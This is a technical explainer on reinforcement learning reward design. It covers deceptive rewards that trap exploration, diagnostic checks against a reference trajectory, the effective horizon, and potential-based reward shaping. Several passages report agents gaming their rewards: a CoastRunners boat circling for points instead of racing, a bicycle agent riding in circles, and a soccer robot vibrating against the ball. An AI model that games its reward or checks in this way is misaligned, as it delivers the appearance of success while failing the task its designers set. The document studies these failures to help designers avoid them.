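# Designing Rewards and State Representations for Tasks Where the Obvious Reward Misleads Exploration

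## How a correct reward can still lead an agent away from the best behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total without being shown the right action. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

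The designer chooses the rule that produces those numbers, and a designer who chooses well can still get a bad result. The rule may put the best behaviour at the top, exactly where the designer wants it, and training may still settle on something much worse, because the early improvements within the agent's reach point the wrong way. Researchers call such a reward deceptive. The word describes the reward; it does not mean that the agent lies. (A separate line of work, which *AI Deception* (2025) covers under the name "deceptive reinforcement learning", does train agents to manipulate an observer's beliefs. That is a different subject.)

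### Rewards, returns and values

The vocabulary here follows Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step the agent is in some *state*, which in practice means the information it has about its situation. It picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and one attempt from start to finish is a run, or episode.

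The agent's aim is the sum of rewards over the whole run, not the next reward alone. That sum is the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives on the k-th step from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1), so with γ = 0.95 a reward on the tenth step counts for about 63% of its full amount. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. A reward is "correct" here when its optimal policy is the behaviour the designer wanted.

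An agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience, and it has experience only of what it has tried. It therefore needs *exploration*, trying actions whose results are not yet known, as well as exploitation, repeating what has worked. Sutton and Barto show what happens without exploration on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each. A "greedy" learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again. It earned a reward of about 1 per step, when 1.55 was possible.

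Every action in that experiment gave its reward immediately, so only bad luck misled the learner. When the good reward comes at the end of a long sequence of actions, the layout of the task can mislead the learner.

### A corridor with two ends

For example, suppose an agent starts at position 2 in a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 12 and moves one position left or right on each step. Reaching position 0 gives a reward of 1, reaching position 12 gives 10, and every other step gives 0. The run ends at either of these two positions, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

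The left end is two steps away, so walking straight there returns 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The right end is ten steps away and returns 10 × 0.95⁹ = 6.30. This reward is correct. Going right is clearly better, and would remain so until the reward at the left end reached about 6.63.

However, an agent that has not yet learned anything moves at random, and a random walk from position 2 reaches position 12 before position 0 only 2/12 of the time, so five runs in six end on the left.

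Now let the agent learn. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose all estimates start at zero, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, tossing a coin to break ties.

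The first run is a random walk, and it probably ends on the left. If it does, its last step raises the estimate for "left" at position 1 above zero. In the second run the agent therefore goes left whenever it stands at position 1, which lowers its chance of reaching the right end from 1 in 6 to 1 in 11. If the second run also ends on the left, the step from 2 to 1 raises the estimate for "left" at position 2, and from the third run on the agent always walks two steps left. The chance that the first two runs both end on the left is 10/12 × 10/11, or 76%.

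Reaching the right end early by luck hardly helps, because Q-learning carries value back only one position per run. The agent learns only about position 11 from the first such run. To learn to turn right at the start, it must reach the right end ten times before it reaches the left end a second time, and the chance of that is about 1 in 117,000.

A little random exploration improves the odds if it happens before the agent has formed a habit, but it is close to useless afterwards. Suppose "left" has come to look better at every position, and the agent picks a random action on 10% of steps. It then steps right only 5% of the time, and reaches the right end in roughly one run in six trillion.

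Experiments on small grids show the same problem. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 eight steps from the start. He replaced the usual penalty for falling into a pit with a reward of 5, and the nearest pit was four steps away. With γ at 0.95, the best policy still went to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. Q-learning ended in a pit in all ten runs, even though it acted at random on 30% of steps. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to 20, the agent still went to the pit, but this was now the best policy under the reward as written. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, and Jueng reports that he at first mistook the exploration failure for a badly written reward.

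Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, varied the timing of exploration. Their agent crossed a slippery eight-by-eight grid with an easy goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1. When random actions faded to 1% over the first half of training, ordinary Q-learning ended up favouring the small goal in 18.8% of 32 runs, compared with none when the fade lasted the whole of training. The paper proposes scaling rewards up as training goes on, which gives recent experience more weight. But at the most extreme rate in this test, doubling the rewards every 100,000 steps, the agent ended up favouring the small goal in 96.9% of runs even with the slower fade.

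### Local optima

Going left is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it, although a much better behaviour exists. This is easier to see with a simpler agent that ignores its position and steps right with a fixed probability p everywhere in the corridor.

| Probability of stepping right | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.68 |
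| 0.8 | 4.48 |
| 1 | 6.30 |

If an agent that always goes left starts to go right occasionally, it only delays its small reward. Its return falls as the probability p of going right increases, until p passes 0.4. A learner that adjusts p in whichever direction raises the expected return will end up always going left if it starts at p = 0.4, and always going right if it starts at p = 0.5.

*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) reports a similar double peak for an agent that explores at a fixed rate when a valuable reward is some distance away. Expected discounted reward has one local maximum at no exploration and another at an intermediate rate. Which peak is higher depends on the distant reward's size and distance. If the reward is small or remote enough, not exploring is best, so an agent that never explores has not necessarily failed.

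### Sparse rewards and deceptive rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every step, so the agent learns nothing from most attempts. Many tasks have rewards that are both sparse and deceptive, but these are different problems, as the corridor shows. If the reward at the left end is removed, leaving only the one at position 12, rewards become sparser and five out of six early runs receive no reward. Yet the greedy Q-learner that succeeded once in 117,000 attempts now always succeeds eventually, after 37.5 runs on average, because no small reward leads it in the other direction.

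Rewarding the agent more often is therefore not enough by itself. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested this on a game in which the agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sends it back. With a reward only for success, five kinds of neural network with memory solved 14–20% of games. Adding a tiny, frequent reward for stepping onto tiles the agent already knew cut the success rate to 2–7%, even though the added reward was too small to change which policy was best.

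The term "deceptive" comes from work on genetic algorithms, programs that breed a population of candidate solutions by combining parts of the good ones. David Goldberg used it in 1987 for problems in which short building blocks, once combined, do not lead to the best overall solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) broadened it to any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following its measure of progress, will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips your fingers harder as you pull them apart. To get free, you have to push them together first, which looks like the opposite of progress.

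That broader definition is awkward because it classifies a problem by whether the algorithm somebody tried failed on it, but whether a reward misleads does depend on the learner. In the same corridor, a Q-learner that starts by moving at random gets stuck, while a one-probability learner that starts at p = 0.5 gets through. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for existing game-playing programs, tested on video games built to lead players away from the best policy. Every program was misled by several kinds of deception, and different programs had different weaknesses.

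### Two robots

Two examples from research on exploration show how easily a sensible designer creates this situation. In the first, from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), a designer wants a robot to go to the refrigerator. A reward given only on arrival matches the goal exactly, but it is sparse, because a robot that moves at random may never arrive. So the designer instead rewards the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the refrigerator. The robot now gets feedback at every step, but that feedback can lead it into a dead end. If a wall is in the way, the spot against the wall is a local optimum, because the robot can only get around the wall by first moving farther from the refrigerator.

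The refrigerator reward goes wrong because the designer replaced the goal with a proxy. In the other example, every part of the reward reflects something the designer wants. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. The reward is sparse because survivors are few, and the designer adds a penalty for damage because robots are expensive. Early in training, a robot that moves around is far more likely to damage itself than to find anyone, so it learns to stay where it is.

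Trained agents do behave like the hypothetical rescue robot. In Pitfall, an Atari game with 32 treasures spread across 255 rooms, many actions lose the player a few points. Ecoffet and colleagues report that standard algorithms learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

Malegaonkar and colleagues ran the cleaner test, again on the invisible path. They penalised the agent 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. An agent that has learned the path never incurs the penalty, so the best policy stays the same. Success fell to zero in all six network designs they tried, including one without memory. The agents ended up moving among tiles they had learned were safe until time ran out. They had already been struggling, with a success rate of at most 20% without the penalty. A matching penalty in a different maze caused no such collapse, which the researchers attribute to that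 maze having nowhere an agent could wait without being penalised. A penalty on exploration seems to do the most harm when an agent can avoid it by staying somewhere safe.

### What a designer can change

A designer in this position can change the reward, the state representation or the search procedure.

Changing the reward is the obvious fix, but it is easy to get wrong. Removing the reward at the left end of the corridor would fix training, but it would also change the task, and the designer may have a reason to value the left end. Rewarding each step to the right would also help, but the refrigerator example shows how this kind of reward can fail when the route to a goal is indirect.

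The state representation determines which situations the agent treats as the same, and so where it applies what it learns. Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science". The one-probability learner treats every position in the corridor as the same, so whatever it learns near the right end immediately applies at the start. This works only because "right" is the best action everywhere in the corridor. In a maze with turns, the same grouping would make the task impossible.

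Changing the search procedure changes neither the task nor its description. Q-learning can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one, so an agent that moves at random throughout training will reach the right end in one run out of six and, given enough runs, will learn that going right is better. Random movement is enough for a corridor of thirteen positions, but it is hopeless in a game that requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards, which is why algorithms such as Go-Explore record the places they have reached and return to them before exploring further.

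## Writing the task reward and finding out why training fails

Before changing the reward, the state representation or the search procedure, a designer has to write a reward that expresses the task and, if training goes badly, find out why. Sutton and Barto write, in a short section near the end of their textbook, that a reward has to frame the designer's goal and assess progress towards it. Neither of the two rewards for the refrigerator robot did both.

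Writing the task reward is easy when the goal is to win a game with a clear score, but much harder for something like a household robot, which needs many skills. Even when the goal is clear, the reward may be sparse.

Sutton and Barto warn that an agent rewarded for subgoals along the way may never reach the overall goal. Suppose the designer of the corridor task adds a bonus of 0.7 each time the agent enters position 3, to encourage it to go right. Walking straight to the right end now returns 7.00. Pacing back and forth between positions 2 and 3 forever returns 0.7 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 7.18, so the best policy is to pace.

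Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward alone and give the agent a first guess at the values instead. With a simple linear estimate, the formula is

v̂(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

where x(s) is a list of numbers describing state s, w holds the weights the agent learns, and v₀ is the designer's guess. The weights start at zero, so the agent begins with the guess and corrects it from experience. If the corridor's Q-learner starts with an estimate of 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left, it walks to the right end on its first run. A bad guess can slow learning down, but it doesn't change what the reward asks for.

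They also recommend changing the reward over time, as animal trainers do, starting with one the agent already earns fairly often and moving gradually towards the real one. If an expert can demonstrate the task, the agent can copy the expert or try to infer the expert's reward, although many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Rewards for limited agents

The last option in Sutton and Barto's section is to search for a reward automatically. An inner loop trains an agent on a candidate reward for a fixed time. An outer loop scores the resulting behaviour by what the designer really wants, and then tries another candidate. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this idea in evolutionary terms, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it into what they call the optimal reward framework. In symbols,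 the search looks for

r* = argmax over r of E[M(τ)]

where τ is a run by the agent after it has trained on reward r, and M is the designer's own score for that run.

If the agent always found the best policy, no reward could do better than M. Real agents have limited time, computing power and information, so a different reward may bring them closer to the designer's goal. Sutton and Barto compare this to taste. Animals can't measure the nutritional value of food directly, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which usually works well enough.

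Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The designer's score counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. Unlike that score, the best reward their search found penalized hunger slightly less when the agent had drunk, which gave the agent a reason to find the water.

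A reward found this way suits one agent, and a more capable agent, or the same agent with different settings, may need a different reward. Testing each candidate reward also takes a full training run, and usually several.

### How experts write rewards in practice

Most designers do a version of this search by hand, adjusting the reward until the agent behaves acceptably. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 published papers on self-driving cars. One of their checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate returns gave it the higher one.

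The other two did badly on a finer check, which asks how often a car can crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway costs 10. Driving has the higher return as long as more than half of trips succeed, which allows a crash every 15 kilometres. To allow only one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million. Under all nine rewards, driving beat staying parked even at crash rates above the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

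With a very large crash penalty, the agent could learn to stay where it is, as the rescue robot does. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is.

They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded both results and ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and noted that some of these checks are impractical to do by hand.

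In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a version of the food-and-water task. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values. The table compares the simple task reward, the reward Singh and colleagues' search found for a version of the task without a time limit, and one participant's choice.

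| Agent's condition | Task reward | Found by search | One participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the participant's values, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step. The values still look sensible because they rank the four conditions from worst to best. Overall, 83% of participants ranked conditions this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. The search instead gave the highest reward to being fed and thirsty, which few people would guess.

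Because the grid was small, Booth and colleagues could calculate the best policy under each submitted reward without training an agent. The rewards led to the behaviour the designer wanted 83% of the time when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners. Nearly all participants (97%) added guidance to the task reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

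Trial and error also fitted rewards to the particular algorithm and settings each participant used. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over training with DDQN, a common algorithm, and submitted one that scored 1,031. The researchers ran these comparisons with standard settings instead of the participants' own, so a discarded reward may have worked poorly with its designer's settings.

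A larger experiment by Booth and colleagues avoided that difficulty. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a Q-learner learned from each, then changed the learner's discount factor or learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The experiment used only one small grid, but it suggests that when a designer judges a reward only by how well an agent learns from it, the result depends partly on the agent's settings.

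### Scoring a known good run

A designer therefore needs a way to check the reward that doesn't depend on the agent. In a large task nobody can calculate the best policy, but the designer can often record a good run by operating the robot or writing a script. This recording is the *reference trajectory*. The designer computes its return under the current reward and compares it with the trained policy's average return.

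If the reference behaviour scores higher than the trained agent, the reward already favours better behaviour that the agent has failed to find or learn. In the corridor, walking right returns 6.30 and the trained agent gets 0.95, so the designer should look at exploration and learning before rewriting the reward.

If the reference scores lower, the reward ranks the two behaviours wrongly. With the bonus at position 3, pacing scores higher than walking right, so better exploration would only help the agent discover pacing sooner. The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored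 about 20% more than human players on average. Comparing its score with that of a recorded run in which a person finished the race would have exposed the problem.

The same comparison would have shown Jueng that only one of his two pit grids had a badly written reward.

The reference only has to be clearly better than what the agent does, not optimal. A parked car was enough to show that seven driving rewards were flawed. The designer has to calculate both returns with the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. In the corridor, going left has the higher return if γ is below about 0.75, even though the undiscounted returns are 10 for the right end and 1 for the left. In a task with randomness, both returns should be averages over many runs.

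A high score for the reference doesn't prove that the reward is correct. A half-trained CoastRunners agent that kept getting stuck against a wall would score less than a human player, and the designer would conclude that it needed to explore more. With more training, it might discover the lagoon. It helps to also score deliberately bad runs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this with the standard rewards for a simulated humanoid robot meant to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted one robot that hopped facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned similar rewards, so the problem was in the rewards themselves and not an odd result of training.

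A low score for the reference should also be interpreted carefully, because the agent may have found a better method than the designer's. Somebody has to watch the run and decide whether it has. Methods that compare a person's rankings of many runs with the reward's rankings need similar care. One such metric, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

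Both kinds of failure are common. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted them across 20 simulated hand-manipulation tasks, using rewards written by Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code. About 21% of the rewards gave no useful learning signal, so reward and success both stayed near zero. Another 10% let agents earn high rewards without completing the task.

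### Finding out whether the agent can reach the reward

When the reference scores higher, the next step is to find out why the agent fell short. The cause could be a simple bug. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) lists missing exploration code and a badly chosen exploration rate among the common faults.

After that, the easiest test is to let the agent act at random and count how often it earns any reward. If it never does, most learning algorithms have nothing to learn from. But finding no reward in 300 runs doesn't mean there is none, because a reward that random actions reach once in 100 runs would still be missed about 5% of the time. Finding some reward isn't enough either, because in the corridor every random run earns a reward, but usually the wrong one. Counting how often a random run matches the reference's result is more useful.

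A designer can run a similar test on a language model by sampling several answers to a problem and checking whether any is correct. *POPE* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on hard problems and tracked the share on which eight attempts produced no correct answer. Adding a bonus for more varied word choices barely changed that share and made the model's output increasingly random. More randomness therefore doesn't always help an agent that can't reach the reward. Eight attempts is also a small sample, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight about two times in three.

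Another test is to start the agent close to the goal. If it can't learn from there, better exploration won't help, and the fault is probably in the learning algorithm, the state representation or the code. If it does learn, the designer can move the start back along the reference trajectory until learning fails, which shows where the difficulty begins. The greedy Q-learner in the corridor almost always succeeds from position 11, but from position 6, halfway between the two ends, it settles on the left end half the time.

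This test requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It can also hide the problem the designer is looking for. If the refrigerator robot starts on the same side of the wall as the refrigerator, the distance reward works, and the result doesn't show that the same reward will trap the robot when it starts on the other side.

### The effective horizon

Counting rewards doesn't show whether random experience leads the agent toward the right actions. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated, for each state and action, the average return from taking that action and then acting at random for the rest of the run. They then checked whether always choosing the action with the highest average would be optimal.

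The study used 155 games and grid puzzles without randomness, most of them shortened so that a program could list every possible state. In 104 of them, choosing actions this way was already optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

The corridor fails this test. At position 2, stepping left and then acting at random returns 0.860 on average, compared with 0.846 for stepping right first. An agent does better if it compares all sequences of three actions before switching to random ones, because three steps right return 1.08, while going straight to the left end still returns 0.95.

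The *effective horizon* measures how much of this looking ahead a task requires. For a task with A possible actions per step, it is

H = k + log_A(m)

where k is the number of actions the agent has to plan in full and m is the number of random runs it needs after each sequence to pick the right one. (The definition uses whichever k gives the smallest H.) Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that solves a task of T steps with about T² × A^H steps of experience. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as large as T and the task is hopeless for large T. If every correct action earns a reward, H hardly grows with T at all. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each solved it in under 1.5 million steps, when the worst case for a task of that length is about 10²⁵.

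Across the 155 tasks, an estimate based on H predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed. It was worse at predicting how much added guidance would help. On 77 grid puzzles with extra rewards, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure did better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70.

The pattern also holds in tasks with some randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) modified the same tasks so that the game repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time. The paper's algorithm, SQIRL, explores only at random and then looks a few steps ahead. It matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and never succeeded where both failed.

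Calculating H exactly requires listing every state, and most real tasks have too many. A designer can estimate it roughly by stopping at points along the reference trajectory, trying each action and then acting at random, and repeating this many times. This takes a lot of runs when two actions are nearly tied. In the corridor, a designer would need about 27,000 runs per action to be reasonably sure that left looks better at position 2. H also does not account for generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar ones, so an agent with a good state representation may solve a task that looks hopeless by this measure.

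### Checking whether the agent keeps what it finds

An agent may also find good behaviour but fail to learn it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes comparing the trained policy with the best runs the agent produced during training. If the best runs are no better than the policy and both fall short of the reference, the agent needs to explore more. If the best runs are much better, the agent had the experience it needed but didn't learn from it.

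In a task without randomness, the designer can replay the actions of the single best run to confirm its score. For tasks with randomness, Berseth averages the best 5% of runs, either over all of training or over the agent's recent experience. He found almost no gap between the best runs and the policy's score in HalfCheetah, an easy simulated running task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game famous for being hard to explore, the policy scored close to zero even though many of the agent's earlier runs had scored much higher. Across a standard set of five Atari games, PPO and DQN scored only a little over 30% of what their best runs did.

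The corridor can produce this kind of failure too. Suppose the Q-learner happens to reach the right end on its first run and then goes left on the next 999. Without discounting, its best run scores 10 and its policy scores 1, so the designer can see that it found the better reward but failed to learn from it. However, the best 5% of runs average only 1.18, which makes the one success easy to miss. A designer looking for rare discoveries should therefore also check the best single run.

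In a game of pure luck that pays 1 half the time, the best 5% of runs average 1 and every policy averages 0.5, so there is a gap even though there is nothing to learn. Random exploration can also lower the score of a good policy. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, Berseth found that DQN came close to its best experience once he turned off its random actions. It is therefore worth testing the policy without exploration before concluding that the agent failed to learn.

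Berseth also tried adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Scores went up, but so did the gap between the best runs and the learned policy. A designer who looks only at the final score may see just a modest improvement from an exploration method that finds excellent behaviour, because the agent learns so little from it.

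## Adding guidance rewards without changing the best behaviour

If the task reward is right but the agent can't reach it, the designer can add rewards for progress. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the guidance reward, but the designer still judges it by R alone. As with the bonus at position 3, the agent may collect guidance rewards without finishing the task.

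### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

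*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a lecture at Brown University, describes a similar problem with a soccer robot. The natural reward is for scoring goals, and the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. Touching the ball repeatedly can then give the robot more reward than scoring, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. Parr notes that it is hard to balance the two rewards to prevent this.

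The corridor shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the designer pays the agent 2 for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. Walking straight to the right end now returns 22.35, of which 16.05 comes from the bonus. But the agent can do better by walking to position 11, next to the goal, and then stepping back and forth between positions 11 and 10 forever:

2(1 + γ + … + γ⁸) + 2(γ¹⁰ + γ¹² + γ¹⁴ + …) = 14.79 + 12.28 = 27.07

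The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches the goal. A designer who scores a recorded walk to the right end will see that it earns less than the trained agent, and that the problem is the reward. However, this test only works once the agent has learned to pace where it earns more than the recorded walk. If it is still pacing between positions 2 and 3, its return is 20.51, which is less than the walk earns, and the designer would wrongly blame exploration. It is safer to score a few hand-written loops as well.

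A smaller bonus does less harm. At position 11, an agent that gets b for each step right can earn 10 + b by entering the goal, or γb/(1 − γ²) = 9.74b by pacing. Pacing earns more when b is above about 1.14. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers that threshold to about 0.21, so it can make a harmless bonus harmful.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this kind of bonus with PPO on two small grid tasks, where the agent had to find a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. They rewarded the agent whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell and did not penalise it when the distance rose. The agent learned neither task in any of the 20 runs. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. When they used the same distance in a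 different formula, the agent failed to learn in only 3 of 20 runs.

### Paying for changes in potential

That formula comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to success. A step from s to s′ then pays

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

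where γ is the discount factor the agent uses in training. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs about the same amount.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property, called *policy invariance*, holds for any choice of Φ, even if the designer is completely wrong about what counts as progress.

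To see why, take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, and the whole sum shrinks to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer makes this term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't change because it depends only on where the run began.

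Since this is true of every run, it is also true on average in tasks with randomness. Shaping changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The action value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which is the same shift for every action in a state. A nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is therefore also nearly optimal in the original one, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper.

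In the corridor, let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the right end, except at the two ends, where it is zero. Φ is −10 at the start, so every policy collects exactly 10 in shaping reward.

| Behaviour from position 2 | Task return | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the right end | 6.30 | 10 | 16.30 |
| Walk to the left end | 0.95 | 10 | 10.95 |
| Pace back and forth forever | 0 | 10 | 10.00 |

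Loops earn exactly zero shaping reward only when there is no discounting. People sometimes explain the theorem by saying that loops never earn any, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes a similar correction. Stepping from position 2 to 3 earns 1.45 and stepping back loses 0.50, so one loop is worth 0.975 after discounting. But an agent that repeats the loop forever collects only 10 in total, the same as it would by walking to the goal.

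Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the γ in the formula. In the corridor, this can change the best policy from walking right to walking left. Suppose the designer makes the potential four times as large and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Walking left then returns 38.75 and walking right returns 38.40. With the correct formula, both would receive 40 in shaping rewards, and walking right would still return 5.35 more.

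### Why no other formula is safe in every task

Ng and colleagues also proved that if F depends on the state, the action and the next state but doesn't have the potential form, then adding F changes the best policy for some combination of transition rules and task rewards.

The argument is simplest without discounting. If all routes between any two states gave the same total shaping reward, the designer could define a state's potential as the total collected on the way there from some fixed state, and F would be the change in potential from one state to the next. So if F does not have this form, some pair of routes between the same two states must give different totals. In a task where the agent has to choose between those two routes, and the one with less shaping reward has a slightly higher task reward, adding F makes the agent choose the wrong one.

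Some bonuses that don't fit the formula are still harmless in particular tasks. For example, a bonus of 1 for each step right leaves the corridor's best policy unchanged because it is below the limit of 1.14. If the reward at the right end were less than about 8.74, the same bonus would make pacing the best policy. A designer therefore needs to know the task well to be sure that such a bonus is safe.

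*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later described all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. This set is larger, because each change only has to be safe in that task. It is harder to use for designing guidance, since checking a bonus this way generally requires knowing which actions are best, which is what the designer is training the agent to find out.

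### Shaping as a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2011, first published in 2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a designer can get the same effect as potential-based shaping without adding any rewards, by adding the potential to the learner's initial Q-value estimates.

To prove it, Wiewiora compared two Q-learners that use the same learning rate and see the same sequence of experiences. The shaped learner starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives r + F after each step. The other learner starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an estimate since the start, and suppose that so far it has been the same for both learners. After the next step, the shaped learner adjusts its estimate in proportion to this error:

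r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The error for the learner without shaping is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it doesn't affect which action gives the maximum. Moving it outside the brackets gives γΦ(s′). This makes the two errors identical, so both learners make the same adjustment. Δ starts at zero for both learners, so it stays equal as long as they see the same experiences, and their estimates differ by exactly Φ(s).

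To also behave the same way, the learners must choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, not by their absolute size. Most common rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate and doing so except for occasional random actions. A learner that acted differently whenever an estimate passed a fixed threshold would not meet this condition. The potential must also stay fixed during training. Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning with a table of estimates and noted that it extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa.

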